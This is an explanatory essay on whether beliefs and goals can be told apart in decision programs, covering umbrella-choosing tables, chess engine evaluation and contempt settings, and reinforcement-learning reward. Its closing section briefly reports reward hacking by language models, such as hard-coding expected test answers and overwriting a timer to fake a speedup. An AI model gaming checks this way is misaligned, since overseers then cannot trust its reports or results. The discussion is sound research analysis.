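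We could instead include the weather in each consequence, so that tea in the rain and tea in the sun count as different consequences. But then no consequence ever occurs in two states, and the assumption no longer constrains anything. The original umbrella tables are already like this, since carrying an umbrella in rain and carrying one in sun are different experiences.

We could learn more from the program's choices if it could affect the weather. If each program controlled a machine that makes rain or sun, and chose by its stored utilities, the 80% program would order sun and leave the umbrella at home, for a utility of 12, while the 50% program would order rain and take the umbrella, for a utility of 16. Mr. Smith could likewise show how much his wife's survival matters to him if he could affect it. *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* (Baccelli 2019) rejects the view, which it attributes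 to the existing literature, that beliefs can be recovered only when the agent has such influence. The solution in *Do bets reveal beliefs?* relies on preferences that go beyond choices, following a theorem by Edi Karni and David Schmeidler.

### Do the stored numbers settle it?

Someone reading the code can find an answer that the decision theorist doesn't get from bets. The 80% program stores 0.8 and multiplies it by 10. If utilities are whatever the algorithm multiplies by probabilities, then the 80% program's utilities are 10, 4, 0 and 12, the 50% program has different ones, and the products-only program has none.

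That test relies on identifying probabilities, but a program can store numbers separately and make them add up to 1 without their being probabilities. A well-known counterexample from finance, raised by a reader in the comments on Abram Demski's *Probability is real and value is complex*, is the risk-neutral measure, which analysts use to price derivatives. Suppose a crash has a 10% chance, and a dollar is worth twice as much to investors in a crash as otherwise. The weights are then 0.1 × 2 and 0.9 × 1, which after rescaling give the crash a "probability" of about 18%. A pricing program can store that 18%, update it and use it to compute averages, even though it partly reflects how much people want money in a crash.

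To find out whether the 0.8 is a belief, we can look for other places where the program uses it. A second decision, such as whether to water the garden, doesn't help, because the factor for rain could apply to the garden too. A line that prints "80% chance of rain" is better evidence. Rewarding the program for accurate forecasts would spoil that evidence, because the program might also give the reward more weight in one kind of weather.

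We could also test how the program responds to probabilities it is told. Suppose a fair lottery will decide the weather, and the program copies the announced chance of rain into its belief table. With the utilities 10, 4, 0 and 12, it advises an umbrella once the chance of rain passes about 44%. With 16, 1.6, 0 and 4.8, it does so at about 17%. *Math for AI safety* describes a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt that uses such switching points in the opposite direction. If the utilities are known and the agent responds well to a wide range of changes in its surroundings, we can infer its causal model of the world from its switching points.

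An interpreter can still say that the 80% program really has the 50% program's utilities. But he must then hold that whenever someone tells the program that rain has a 50% chance, it believes the chance is 20% and stores that belief as 0.5. If the program got its 0.8 by counting rainy days, he must hold that it expects tomorrow to be unlike the days it counted. The principle of charity counts heavily against this reading of a program with these extra lines. The bare two-table program doesn't have them, and its stored numbers are a weak reason for preferring one division into probabilities and utilities to another.

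### Jeffrey and Bolker's transformation

In Jeffrey and Bolker's theory, even acts have a probability P as well as a value V. Schwarz explains in *A note on the scaling of desirability* that if A and B can't both be true, the value of "A or B" is the average of the values of A and B, weighted by how likely each is given that one of them is true.

Demski draws this as geometry, using an idea that he credits to Scott Garrabrant and, before him, to Vladimir Nesov. Let Q = P · V. For events that exclude each other, both P and Q simply add, so we can draw each event as an arrow that goes P to the right and Q up. The value V is then the slope of the arrow, and the agent prefers steeper arrows. Stretching, shearing or rotating the whole picture keeps the arrows in the same order of preference, provided that nobody reflects it and that every arrow still points to the right. Written out, these transformations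 are

P′(E) = P(E) · (c·V(E) + d)

V′(E) = (a·V(E) + b) / (c·V(E) + d)

with ad − bc > 0, and with c·V(E) + d > 0 for every event that has a positive probability. The numbers a and b supply the familiar freedom of scale and zero point, and d makes the probabilities add up to 1. The new freedom is c. When c is above 0, events with higher values become more probable relative to the rest, and values are compressed at the top to make up for it. The earlier example of success and failure, where utilities of 1 and −1 became 1 and −3, has a = 1.5, b = 0, c = 0.5 and d = 1.

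To apply this to the 80% program, we have to give its acts probabilities too. Suppose the acts are equally likely, and a = 1, b = 0, c = 0.1 and d = 0.44.

| Event | P | V | P′ | V′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Umbrella and rain | 0.4 | 10 | 0.576 | 6.94 |
| Umbrella and sun | 0.1 | 4 | 0.084 | 4.76 |
| No umbrella and rain | 0.4 | 0 | 0.176 | 0 |
| No umbrella and sun | 0.1 | 12 | 0.164 | 7.32 |

Taking the umbrella still has the higher expected utility, about 6.67 to 3.53, and the four outcomes are still ranked in the same order. But the chance of rain is now 87% if the program takes the umbrella and 52% if it doesn't, as though taking the umbrella were evidence of rain. Demski finds the same oddity in an example with two paths, where a rotation makes taking the left path evidence that the right path is better.

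These preferences contain more information than choices between umbrellas, because they also rank pieces of news, such as "it is sunny and you have no umbrella". The transformation therefore allows fewer changes to the probabilities and utilities than the factors a(s) did. It can't turn the 80% program into the 50% program, because the two rank the outcomes differently. Demski shows that the probabilities are unique only if some events have arbitrarily high values and others arbitrarily low ones. In the umbrella table, where values run from 0 to 12, c can be anything between about −0.16 and 0.18.

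Demski takes this to suggest that probability and utility are meaningless in isolation. On this view, a probability is better understood as a measure of how much the agent cares about what happens in a possible world than as an estimate of an objective quantity. In a later comment, he adds that an agent can have an expected value for every event without having a utility function that those values are expectations of. He thinks this fits people better, since they can compare two events fairly easily but can hardly compare two complete descriptions of the world.

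Several readers objected. One preferred to follow the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who derived probabilities from conditions on beliefs alone, before any mention of preferences. Another couldn't see how an agent's choice could be correlated with hidden facts. Demski agreed that the correlation is weird, but said that it follows from the axioms and that excluding it, as systems such as Savage's do, is cheating. He also conceded that it may be absurd to require preferences between any two events, including events the agent can't control.

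The second reader's complaint is decisive for a program we can read. The 80% program stores only one chance of rain and uses it for both acts, but every permitted value of c except 0 requires two different chances. Reading the code therefore rules out this transformation, but not the factors 1.6 and 0.4.

### Goals written as probabilities

Active inference, a theory from neuroscience, makes goals more like beliefs by writing the goal as a probability distribution. *Math for AI safety* describes an agent with a goal distribution g over observations, which gives high probability to what the agent would like to observe. The "surprise" of an observation x is −log g(x), and the agent acts to keep its expected surprise low. For example, if g is concentrated on a body temperature of 37°C, being cold has high surprise, so the agent puts on a coat.

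The translation from utilities is short:

u(x) = log g(x) + constant

Over several steps, the logarithms add up. Any bounded utility on observations can take this form. To convert the 80% program, we assume that it observes the weather and whether it has an umbrella, and we halve its utilities to 5, 2, 0 and 6, which changes no choice. Raising 2 to each of these powers gives 32, 4, 1 and 64. Dividing each by their sum, 101, gives a goal distribution of about 32% for umbrella and rain, 4% for umbrella and sun, 1% for no umbrella and rain, and 63% for no umbrella and sun. In base-2 logarithms, the expected surprise is about 2.26 for taking the umbrella and 5.46 for leaving it, so the agent takes it.

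This agent contains two probability distributions, and only one of them is a belief. Their form doesn't show which, but they have different roles, so the barometer reading changes the agent's probability of rain without changing its goal distribution. If an agent used its own predictions as its goal, it would minimise surprise by going to the most predictable place available, such as a dark, quiet room. *Math for AI safety* gives the separate goal distribution as part of the standard answer to this objection to minimising surprise. Writing a utility as a logarithm therefore changes the notation without mixing the goal into the beliefs, whereas Jeffrey and Bolker's transformation does mix them.

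The rest of that answer is a second term in the agent's score, which rewards the information it expects to gain about the hidden state. The agent computes this term from its belief table without using the utilities. An observation that reveals tomorrow's weather for certain is worth 1 bit to an agent with beliefs of 0.5 and 0.5, but only about 0.72 bits to one with 0.8 and 0.2. If the 80% and 50% programs valued information this way, they could make different choices about whether to consult a barometer, and we would have a reason to keep the factor in one table and not the other. The scale of the utilities would also matter, because doubling them makes the agent give up more information for the same gain in what it wants.

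### Direction of fit

Philosophers, among them Elizabeth Anscombe, Lloyd Humberstone and Michael Smith, distinguish beliefs from desires by their direction of fit. We should change our beliefs to match the world, and change the world to match our desires. If my coat is wet and I believe it is dry, I should change my belief, but if I want it to be dry, I should dry it. *Math for AI safety* draws the same contrast in active inference, where perception changes the belief to fit the world and action changes the world to fit the goal.

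The idea can describe how a state behaves or set a standard for it. As a description, it amounts to the response-to-evidence test plus a condition about action. Both two-table programs pass, because the barometer changes their probabilities while their utilities stay fixed and steer them towards some outcomes. This puts the labels on the right tables, but we still don't know where the factors 1.6 and 0.4 belong.

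If we apply the description to the factors themselves, they may belong with the utilities, because they never respond to evidence. The same reasoning applies to the 80% program's prior, its starting probabilities, which don't come from the barometer either. If everything that evidence leaves fixed counts as desire, then the whole prior does, and the program's beliefs start at 0.5 and 0.5. Moving the prior into the utilities requires factors of exactly 1.6 and 0.4, so a strict reading of the test turns the 80% program into the 50% program.

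Even that result depends on how we count the states. If we split rain into light and heavy rain, equal starting probabilities give rain a total probability of two thirds, and the factors change again.

Direction of fit gives a different answer if we treat it as a standard that beliefs should match the world. If it rains on 80% of days like this one, the belief table should contain 0.8, and any extra factor would make it wrong. Most people would probably divide the tables this way. But the standard only determines what an accurate agent would believe, and this agent may not be accurate. If it actually rains on half of such days, the 80% program might overestimate the chance of rain, or it might estimate the chance correctly and care more about what happens when it rains.

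## A chess engine and its evaluation function

The weather was uncertain for the umbrella programs, but their tables covered everything that could happen. A chess engine, a program that chooses chess moves, has the complete rules and the complete position, and nothing is left to chance. But it doesn't have time to calculate where most of its moves lead, so it scores positions with numbers instead. These numbers decide nearly every move, and they look a lot like utilities.

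### Search with a cut-off

Following every line of play to the end of the game is possible in principle, but it would take a chess engine far too long. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), the mathematician Claude Shannon estimated that a typical position has about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives roughly 1,000 possibilities, and a game of 40 moves gives about 10¹²⁰. He calculated that a machine checking one line every microsecond would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move.

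Shannon proposed looking a few moves ahead and then stopping. At the cut-off, an evaluation function gives each position a quick score without searching any further. The engine then works backwards by a rule called minimax. Where it is White's turn, the position gets the highest score among the positions that White can move to, and where it is Black's turn, it gets the lowest. Shannon's example of an evaluation function can be written as

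f = 200·ΔK + 9·ΔQ + 5·ΔR + 3·ΔB + 3·ΔN + ΔP − 0.5·(ΔD + ΔS + ΔI) + 0.1·ΔM + …

Each Δ means White's count minus Black's. The first six letters stand for kings, queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns. D, S and I stand for doubled, backward and isolated pawns, which are hard to defend. M is mobility, the number of legal moves a side has. Shannon called the weights 0.5 and 0.1 rough estimates. The 200 is an artificial way to include checkmate, and any number larger than the greatest possible sum of the other terms would work.

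The formula can be badly wrong in the middle of an exchange. If White has just taken a queen and Black is about to take one back, the formula scores White as a queen ahead. Shannon therefore wanted the search to continue along such lines until the position was quiet.

The queen's value of 9 comes from experience. Shannon describes such rules as generalisations from many games, with only statistical validity, so the 9 seems like a belief that players with an extra queen tend to win. But the engine uses it the way the umbrella programs used their utilities, adding up the score for each option and choosing the highest.

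### A queen or a mate

Suppose material is even and White can either take Black's queen or give check with a rook. If White takes the queen, Black's best reply wins a pawn, and White's next move gains nothing more. If White gives check, Black can capture the rook or move the king, and either way White can checkmate on the next move. The table uses only Shannon's material weights and counts a checkmated king as lost.

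| Half-moves searched | Take the queen | Check with the rook | Engine's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 0 | Take the queen |
| 2 | 8 | −5 | Take the queen |
| 3 | 8 | 195 | Check with the rook |

When the engine searches two half-moves ahead, the check looks worse than before, because Black can take the rook without losing a piece in return. Searching a third half-move reveals the mate, which is worth 200 minus 5 for the lost rook. The engine now no longer takes the queen, although its weights are the same.

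In *A Unified Theory of Heuristic Evaluation Functions and Its Applications to Learning* (1986), Jens Christensen and Richard Korf said that a good evaluation function predicts the outcome of a search and stays constant along a solution path. In chess, the second condition means that the score shouldn't change while both sides play their best moves. Material fails this condition, since it goes from 0 to −5 to 195 along the winning line. Both conditions are needed, because a function that scored every position as 0 would be constant but predict nothing.

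On this account, an evaluation is a prediction of what more search would find. The 9 is then an estimate, which suggests a way to distinguish estimates from goals.

### Searching to the end

The test of unlimited search asks which numbers would still affect the engine's choices if it could search as deeply as it liked. Let r(P) be the result of a finished game, with +1 for a White win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. To keep any forced win ahead of any estimate, we rescale f so that its values lie strictly between −1 and +1. The score of a position with d half-moves left to search is then

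- V_d(P) = r(P), if the game is over at P
- V_0(P) = f(P), if the search stops at P before the game is over
- V_d(P) = the highest V_{d−1} among the next positions if White is to move, or the lowest if Black is

Every game must end, because fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move make a draw. Shannon puts the longest possible game at 6,350 moves by each side. A search of 12,700 half-moves therefore reaches the end of every line, and the engine never computes f. Changing the value of a queen from 9 to 0 or −9 would not affect its moves, but replacing r with −r would make it play to lose. By this test, f is an estimate and r is the goal. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Evaluation* also states that an engine that could search every line to the end would need only the values −1, 0 and 1.

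The result depends on the code keeping r and f separate, but Shannon's formula combines them. Applied to finished games, the formula gives 200 for a checkmate after losing nothing and 195 for one after losing a rook, so even an engine with unlimited computing power would try to save its rooks on the way to mate. It would also choose to stalemate the opponent when a queen ahead, for a score of 9, rather than draw with even material. Shannon can't have wanted either, since he names checkmate as the ultimate goal.

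Even when r is separate, the test recovers less than a utility function. Gomboc, Buro and Marsland point out in *Tuning evaluation functions by maximizing concordance* that minimax depends only on which of two positions is better, not on how much better it is. (Engines do use differences between scores to decide which lines to skip, but only to save time.) An engine with no limit on its search would make the same moves if wins, draws and losses were scored 100, 99 and −5 instead of 1, 0 and −1.

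A limited engine needs a value for a draw because it often has to choose between moves whose results are uncertain. Suppose one move gives a 45% chance of winning, a 10% chance of drawing and a 45% chance of losing, while a safer move gives 10%, 86% and 4%. If a win is worth 1 point and a draw half a point, the safer move is better, by 0.53 to 0.50. If a draw is worth only 0.4, the riskier move is better, by 0.49 to about 0.44. Tournament rules award half a point for a draw, and most people would count that value as part of a player's goal. The test discards it because an unlimited engine never has to weigh the chance of one result against the chance of another.

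### Quicker mates

In the example above, taking the queen might also win, but more slowly. Both moves would then have an exact value of +1, and an unlimited engine would have no reason to prefer the check. Shannon notes that for a player with unlimited intellect, the smallest winning advantage is as good as mate in one. Such a player would still win eventually, because it would never delay long enough for its opponent to claim a draw under the fifty-move rule.

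An engine that plays imperfectly can throw away a won game. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that evaluates positions with a neural network, did this after its developers connected it to a tablebase, a database of solved endgames. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Tablebase support and Leela weirdness in endgame* (2018), the engine could look up whether certain positions were won but not how to make progress in them. With seven pieces on the board and a 99% chance of winning, it might give away material to reach a six-piece position that the tablebase listed as won, which counted as 100%. The tablebase was correct that perfect play would win, but the engine had to play the position without help and couldn't play perfectly, so it was not rare for it to draw or lose.

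Engines therefore usually score a quick win above a slow one. Stockfish, another open-source engine, scores a won tablebase position at 200 pawns and subtracts 0.01 for each half-move needed to reach it. A score of 199.50 means that the engine can force such a position in 25 moves. Engines commonly score forced mates the same way, subtracting a little for each half-move before the mate.

With unlimited search, an engine that subtracts points for delay would always choose the fastest mate. By the test, speed is therefore part of the goal, although programmers added the subtraction because search is limited. If we changed the test to cover only what would guide the engine's choices once it had no more use for shortcuts, we would first have to decide which lines of code are shortcuts, which the test was supposed to determine.

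The programmers' reasons do settle the question here. The same line would express the goal in a program for solving chess problems, where the task is to mate in as few moves as possible, but it is a technique in an engine built to win games. However, anyone who argues this way is relying on the test of origin in design, and no longer on the search for a limit.

### Contempt

Some engines have also had a setting called contempt, which makes them avoid draws against weaker opponents. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Contempt Factor* defines it as the program's estimated superiority over its opponent, which the engine uses as the score of a draw. The engine therefore uses a belief about its opponent as the value of an outcome.

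*Add experimental contempt factor* (Costalba, 2012), Stockfish's first version of contempt, gave draws by repetition or the fifty-move rule a negative score instead of zero. An engine with unlimited computation would still read this score, but it would affect only choices between draws, because a draw at −0.2 still falls between a win and a loss. If stalemate still counted as 0, the engine would prefer stalemate to repetition, which nobody intended. A penalty that made a draw as bad as a loss would change much more, because the engine would no longer settle for a draw in a losing position. In Armageddon games, a draw does count as a loss for White.

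Later developers of Stockfish treated contempt as a technique. Stéphane Nicolet (2018), in *Dev Builds » 20180123-1326*, set it to 20 centipawns, or a fifth of a pawn, by default to keep the engine from simplifying too soon when it was slightly behind. A player who didn't mind draws could use contempt for the same reason. Nicolet (2021), in *Dev Builds » 20210621-2058*, later removed the option because nobody had managed to make it work with Stockfish's new neural network.

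*The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation* (Leela Chess Zero, 2023) describes separate settings for the two sides of contempt in Leela. DrawScore changes the value of a draw, while Contempt changes the predicted chances of a win, draw or loss according to the difference in the players' ratings. Either can make the engine turn down a draw. Suppose a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, and the engine can either repeat the position for a certain draw or play on.

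| Setting | Worth of a draw | Chances of win, draw and loss if it plays on | Score for playing on | Score for the draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 30%, 35%, 35% | −0.05 | 0 |
| Draw penalty | −0.2 | 30%, 35%, 35% | −0.12 | −0.2 |
| Weaker opponent | 0 | 40%, 35%, 25% | 0.15 | 0 |

The engine takes the draw in the first row and plays on in the other two. An opponent who saw only the decision to play on couldn't tell whether the engine had changed its value for a draw or its prediction. Leela's code has separate settings for these. In Stockfish's old code, a programmer who believed the opponent was weak had to enter that belief by lowering the value of a draw.

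Leela's users can also apply the prediction setting partially. The developers suggest a value of 0.5 for preparing openings, as a compromise between "realistic" and "objective" evaluation, and warn that higher values gradually lead to overplaying. A user who adjusts the prediction to get bolder moves is treating it as more than a belief about the opponent, even though it is in the part of the algorithm where such a belief would belong.

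### Why the unlimited engine should decide

The test also assumes that we should identify an engine's utility function from a version of the engine that nobody could build. Shannon imagines two players of unlimited intellect, Mr. A and Mr. B, who survey the pieces, and then either one resigns or they agree to a draw. When a real engine chooses its opening moves, none of the lines it examines reaches the end of the game. Every number it compares therefore comes from f, and deleting r from the code would not change those moves.

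Altering f, on the other hand, changes those moves at once. Shannon observes that high values on positional weaknesses produce a positional player, and calls this a change of "style". The word fits only if the goal has stayed the same. If a queen's value were raised to 300, with the king still at 200, the engine would accept checkmate to save its queen, and it would be odd to call that a change of style. The word seems right for a small change only because we already think of the queen as a means to checkmate.

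The limited engine provides some evidence for this view. Shannon notes that it will readily sacrifice a queen to give checkmate, provided that the combination falls within its computing limits. Still, the priority of checkmate over the queen doesn't prove that the queen is only a means to checkmate. Someone who would spend all their savings to stay alive may also want the savings for their own sake.

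A better argument comes from how people correct the weights. Gomboc and colleagues explain that programmers mainly judge a change to an engine by its results over many games. If engines that valued a queen at 8 instead of 9 won more often, programmers would change the weight, but no number of games could persuade them to score a loss above a win. This is the response-to-evidence test again, applied to the engine together with its programmers. A program that tunes its own weights would contain the whole process. Arthur Samuel's early checkers program tuned its own weights, though Gomboc and colleagues report that it kept the value of a piece advantage fixed while the others changed. Read strictly, the test would count extra pieces as that program's goal, although in checkers, as in chess, they are a means of winning.

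It also matters which limits we remove. The engine in the derivation has unlimited depth but still assumes a perfect opponent. If the starting position is a draw with best play, as Shannon suspected, this engine would rate all the moves that keep the draw equally, including ones that pose no problems for the opponent. An engine that could also calculate exactly how its opponent would respond would choose a move that this particular opponent answers badly. It would not need a contempt setting, because it could calculate what the setting only estimates. Contempt is clearly a technique under that idealisation, but with unlimited depth alone it remains in the code as a number that can decide between draws.

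The test therefore separates material from results well, but chess is about as favourable a case as it could have, because the rules specify where every line of play ends and who has won. For a program that gives advice about umbrellas, someone would first have to decide how far into the future to calculate and what to count at that point.

### From pawns to winning chances

Chess engines no longer score positions as Shannon did. For many years, Stockfish used a longer formula of the same kind as Shannon's. *Chess* (Cafiero, 2026) reproduces a part of it that adds up terms for material, mobility, threats, king safety and other features. Since version 16.1, Stockfish has relied entirely on neural networks to evaluate positions, and their scores bear little relation to pawn counts.

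The developers now tie the scores to game results. According to Stockfish's documentation, a score of +1.0 means a 50% chance of winning, and 0.0 means equal chances of winning and losing but a draw nearly every time. These figures come from a model fitted to games that Stockfish played against itself. *Dev Builds » 20200701-0533* (VandeVondele, 2020) describes an early version, which used a few million test games to predict the win rate from the score and the number of half-moves played. Because the same score can mean different chances at different stages of the game, Stockfish's *WDL model* sets +1.0 to a 50% chance of winning at move 32.

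Leela's network learns to predict results directly from games the engine plays against itself. It originally produced a single number. Leela Chess Zero's *Win-Draw-Loss evaluation* (2020) explains that this number counted a draw as half a win, so it was an expected score, not a probability of winning. A value of 0.5 could mean a certain draw or an even chance of winning and losing. Networks since July 2019 have predicted wins, draws and losses separately.

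The post gives an example in which the chances of a win, draw and loss are 39.5%, 32.4% and 28.1%. With 1 point for a win and half a point for a draw, the expected score is 0.395 + 0.5 × 0.324 = 0.557. If a draw counts as a loss, it is 0.395. This is the textbook formula, which multiplies the predicted chance of each outcome by its value, so 1, ½ and 0 are the utilities by the test of role in the computation. The older network's score also depended on the half point, but someone reading only the playing program wouldn't have found it as a separate number, because it had entered through the training results and become part of everything the network learned.

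A score isn't a belief just because it is calibrated, meaning that it matches how often games are won. A calibrated score does look more like a belief than Shannon's 9 does. But we could record how often players with each score from Shannon's formula go on to win, and print the percentages beside the scores. The engine wouldn't use the percentages, so it would choose the same moves. Beliefs also don't have to be calibrated, since overconfident people have beliefs.

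It's also unclear what a calibrated score would be a belief about. With perfect play, any position is a win, a draw or a loss, so a 50% chance of winning depends on the players' limitations. Stockfish's figures describe games between two copies of itself, with a minute each and 0.6 seconds added per move. According to its documentation, even a position with a negative score could be won against a weak opponent. A score of −0.5 is a poor forecast of a game against a beginner, although it may be accurate for a game between two copies of Stockfish.

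In *Inexplicit Information*, the philosopher Robert Cummins (1986) gives two necessary conditions for belief that go beyond accuracy. A representation must be available as a premise in reasoning and open to assessment against evidence. Leela's three predictions meet both conditions fairly well. The engine combines them with the value of a draw, and game results correct them during training. Its developers also worked to make the predictions realistic. For example, they correct for the effect that deliberate blunders in training games have on the results.

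Even so, the predictions depend on the goal, because they describe games between players who pursue it. Leela's developers once trained a network entirely on Armageddon games, in which White has to win. White should take more risks in such games, so the same position could lead to more wins and more losses, and an accurate network would assign it different probabilities. Learned value functions in general depend on the goal in this way, since they predict the results of a particular way of playing. Leela's network may also do some looking ahead itself, which would make it harder to separate the search from the evaluation.

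### The queen that comes out early

People also describe engines as having aims that appear nowhere in the code. In the best-known example, which Cummins quotes, the philosopher Daniel Dennett recalls the designer of a chess program saying of a rival program, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful because an opponent could usually count on chasing that queen around the board. But according to Dennett, the program had no explicit representation that meant anything like "I should get my queen out early".

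The designer said the engine "thinks" it should bring its queen out early, but saying it "wants" to would have led to the same predictions about its moves. A player who brings the queen out early might like having it in play, or might mistakenly believe that doing so helps them win.

Shannon's formula can produce this habit through its mobility term. After each side has moved its king's pawn two squares, White has 29 legal moves, and Black would also have 29 if it were Black's turn. If White moves the queen to h5, White's count rises to 39 and Black's falls to 26. The difference of 13 is worth 1.3 pawns. The usual knight move to f3 blocks White's queen and a pawn, leaving White with 27 moves to Black's 29, for a score of −0.2. Neither move changes the material or pawn structure, so an engine that looked one half-move ahead would prefer the queen move by 1.5 pawns, although the formula has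 no term for when to move a queen.

Cummins describes several other ways in which a program could acquire the habit.

- It could have a rule for setting itself the goal of deploying its highest-rated piece. The goal "deploy the queen" would then exist in memory while the program ran, even though nobody had written it in the code. Cummins finds this case boring and assumes that Dennett meant something else.
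- It could consider its least valuable pieces first and move on only if none of them had an acceptable move. If its standard for acceptable moves demanded too much aggression for an opening, it would reach the queen too soon.
- It could use weak tactics for controlling the centre, which good opponents exploited by forcing the queen out to defend the knights. Cummins says that in this case the goal is really the opponent's.
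- It could contain the instruction "if it is early in the game, deploy the queen".

Even in the last case, Cummins denies that the program believes it should deploy its queen. The instruction reflects what the programmer believed, but the program executes it without representing it, much as a rubber band stretches when someone pulls it. The program does represent the positions of the pieces, because it builds a record of them and reasons from that record.

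This distinction is a problem for the claim that r is the engine's goal. An engine that scores a win as +1 executes that rule, but it can do so without representing the thought that winning is good. If executing a rule isn't enough for a belief, anyone who says it is enough for a goal needs to explain why. One possible explanation is that a belief has to be available for checking against evidence, while a goal may only need to direct the choice between outcomes that the engine does represent. Whenever the search reaches the end of a game, r directs that choice.

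In all of Cummins's cases except the first, the engine doesn't compare positions by whether the queen is out. With unlimited search, the mobility term would produce the early queen move only if that move also led to the best result. Under the test, the habit is therefore a mistake about how to win. But the opponent faces the engine with limited search, and "it thinks it should get its queen out early" is more useful for predicting its next few moves than knowing that its goal is checkmate.

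## Reward, value and policy in a reinforcement-learning agent

Leela's network learned to score positions from the results of its own games. This is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, guided by a number called the reward. Somebody has to write the code that defines what earns reward. That code seems a good place to look for a utility function, though a trained agent can often run without it.

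### Four quantities in a corridor

Consider a corridor with three places, s0, s1 and the goal. At s0 and s1, the agent can advance or wait. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the run, and every other step gives 0. The discount γ is 0.9, so a reward that comes one step later counts for 0.9 as much. The standard definitions, as given by Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, are:

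- The reward R(s, a, s′) is the number the agent gets for taking action a in state s and arriving in s′.
- The policy π gives the probability of each action in each state.
- The value V(s) is the expected discounted sum of rewards from s onwards if the agent follows π.
- The Q-value Q(s, a) is the same sum if the agent first takes action a and then follows π.
- The advantage is A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), which is how much better the action is than the policy's average.

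The Bellman equation links the value of a state to the values of the states that follow it:

Q(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γ·V(s′)]

V(s) = E[Q(s, a)]

The first average is over the states that might come next, and the second is over the actions that the policy might take.

Under the best policy, which always advances, s1 has a value of 1 and s0 has a value of 0.9. Waiting once at s0 reduces the total from 0.9 to 0.81, an advantage of −0.09. Waiting once at s1 reduces it from 1 to 0.9, an advantage of −0.1. If the agent instead tossed a coin at every step to decide whether to advance or wait, the values would be about 0.91 at s1 and 0.74 at s0. The value of s0 therefore depends on the agent's policy and the length of the corridor as well as on the reward. It combines a goal with a forecast, as does the value of 9 that Shannon gave to a queen.

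### What the agent keeps after training

An actor-critic agent has two learned parts. The actor is the policy, and the critic is an estimate of the values. After each step, the agent computes

δ = r + γ·V(s′) − V(s)

where r is the reward it has just received. This δ is an estimate of the action's advantage. The agent moves V(s) by some fraction of δ, and makes the action more likely if δ is positive and less likely if it is negative.

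Suppose the critic's value for every state starts at 0 and the fraction is a half. When the agent first advances from s1 to the goal, δ is 1, so V(s1) rises to 0.5. On the next run, advancing from s0 to s1 earns no reward, but δ is 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45, so the agent becomes more likely to advance from s0 as well.

After training ends, the actor chooses every action without using the critic or the reward. The agent would still walk to the goal if someone deleted the critic and disconnected the reward signal, or changed the reward for reaching the goal from 1 to −1. By the test of altering the part, neither the critic nor the reward is the trained agent's utility function. But if training resumed with the reward of −1, the agent would gradually learn to stay away from the goal, so the test's result depends on whether we count the learning rule as part of the decision algorithm.

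In many systems, the reward function is outside the agent, even during training. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) treats a language model in training as the agent and the evaluator that scores its answers as the environment. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025), the model has to find a path through a graph, and the reward function extracts the final answer from the model's response and compares it with the true path. That comparison would count as the objective under the test of origin in design, but it isn't a component of the algorithm that chooses the model's words.

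Other designs need their learned values to choose actions. Some agents pick the action with the highest stored Q-value, and some engines search ahead and score positions with a learned value function. Once they have learned these values, they no longer need the reward signal, unless their search reaches states where it computes the reward directly.

### Whether trained agents pursue reward

Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) mainly discusses policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly, as the actor's update does. In these methods, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. Turner suggests replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater", because "reward" sounds like something the agent must enjoy.

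His example is a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever the robot puts trash in a can. At those moments, the robot's computations are about trash, so the button strengthens its tendencies to recognise trash and pick it up. If the robot later learns what the button does, nothing in its training has given it a reason to press the button itself. It could predict that pressing the button would turn it into a robot that presses buttons and ignores trash, which would be a reason not to press it.

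Turner concludes that trained agents will not primarily value their reward signal. Turner also concludes that reward isn't a kind of utility function, because its role is to change the agent, not to express how good an outcome is.

Turner answers the objection that training selects agents for getting a lot of reward by arguing that it selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent gets reward only at the goal, and the goal is the only red object, then training equally favours agents that seek reward, the goal or red things. Theorems also show that certain learning algorithms reach the best policy for a given reward function, but they assume a learner that explores thoroughly. Turner points out that such a learner would end up crossing the world to take a very rewarding drug, whereas people can avoid trying it.

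*When is reward ever the optimization target?* (2024), a discussion on LessWrong, contains a counterexample from the pseudonymous writer Gwern. A small network with no inputs learns to choose between two levers when only the left one gives reward. If the trainer then freezes its weights and swaps the levers, it keeps choosing left. A second network, trained by the same method, has a memory and receives a history of its own rewards. After the swap, it picks the unrewarded lever perhaps five times and then switches to the rewarded one, although its weights are also frozen. In effect, it has learned to estimate the probability that the levers have been swapped.

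Disconnecting the second network's reward signal would change its behaviour, so Turner's first conclusion doesn't hold for every policy these methods produce. But Gwern adds that this network could be replaced on the lever task by a single line of code, which would repeat the last action if recent rewards were high enough and switch otherwise. That line would respond to reward much as Alexander's robot responds to blue, without assigning a number to any outcome. Following a changing reward therefore doesn't show that an agent contains a utility function.

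*Two Notions of a Goal* (2025) accepts that agents don't usually learn to pursue reward itself, but argues that an agent that keeps learning needs reward as a measure of success. Such an agent must repeatedly choose between an option it knows is good and an untried one that might be better, and it needs a common scale to compare them. An agent whose training has ended doesn't face this choice in the same way, because its estimates no longer change.

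Language models are trained on text about reward before their reinforcement learning begins, which complicates Turner's argument. In *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target* (2025), he withdraws an earlier argument that agents would learn other goals before they could form the idea of reward. He still distinguishes pursuing the reward signal for its own sake from finding an unintended way to do well at a task, such as writing code that contains the expected test answers. He thinks nearly all observed "reward hacking" is the second kind. One commenter offered a borderline case in which a model had to make a function run faster and overwrote the timer. Another replied that the timer, like a camera, is an input to the reward function, not part of it.

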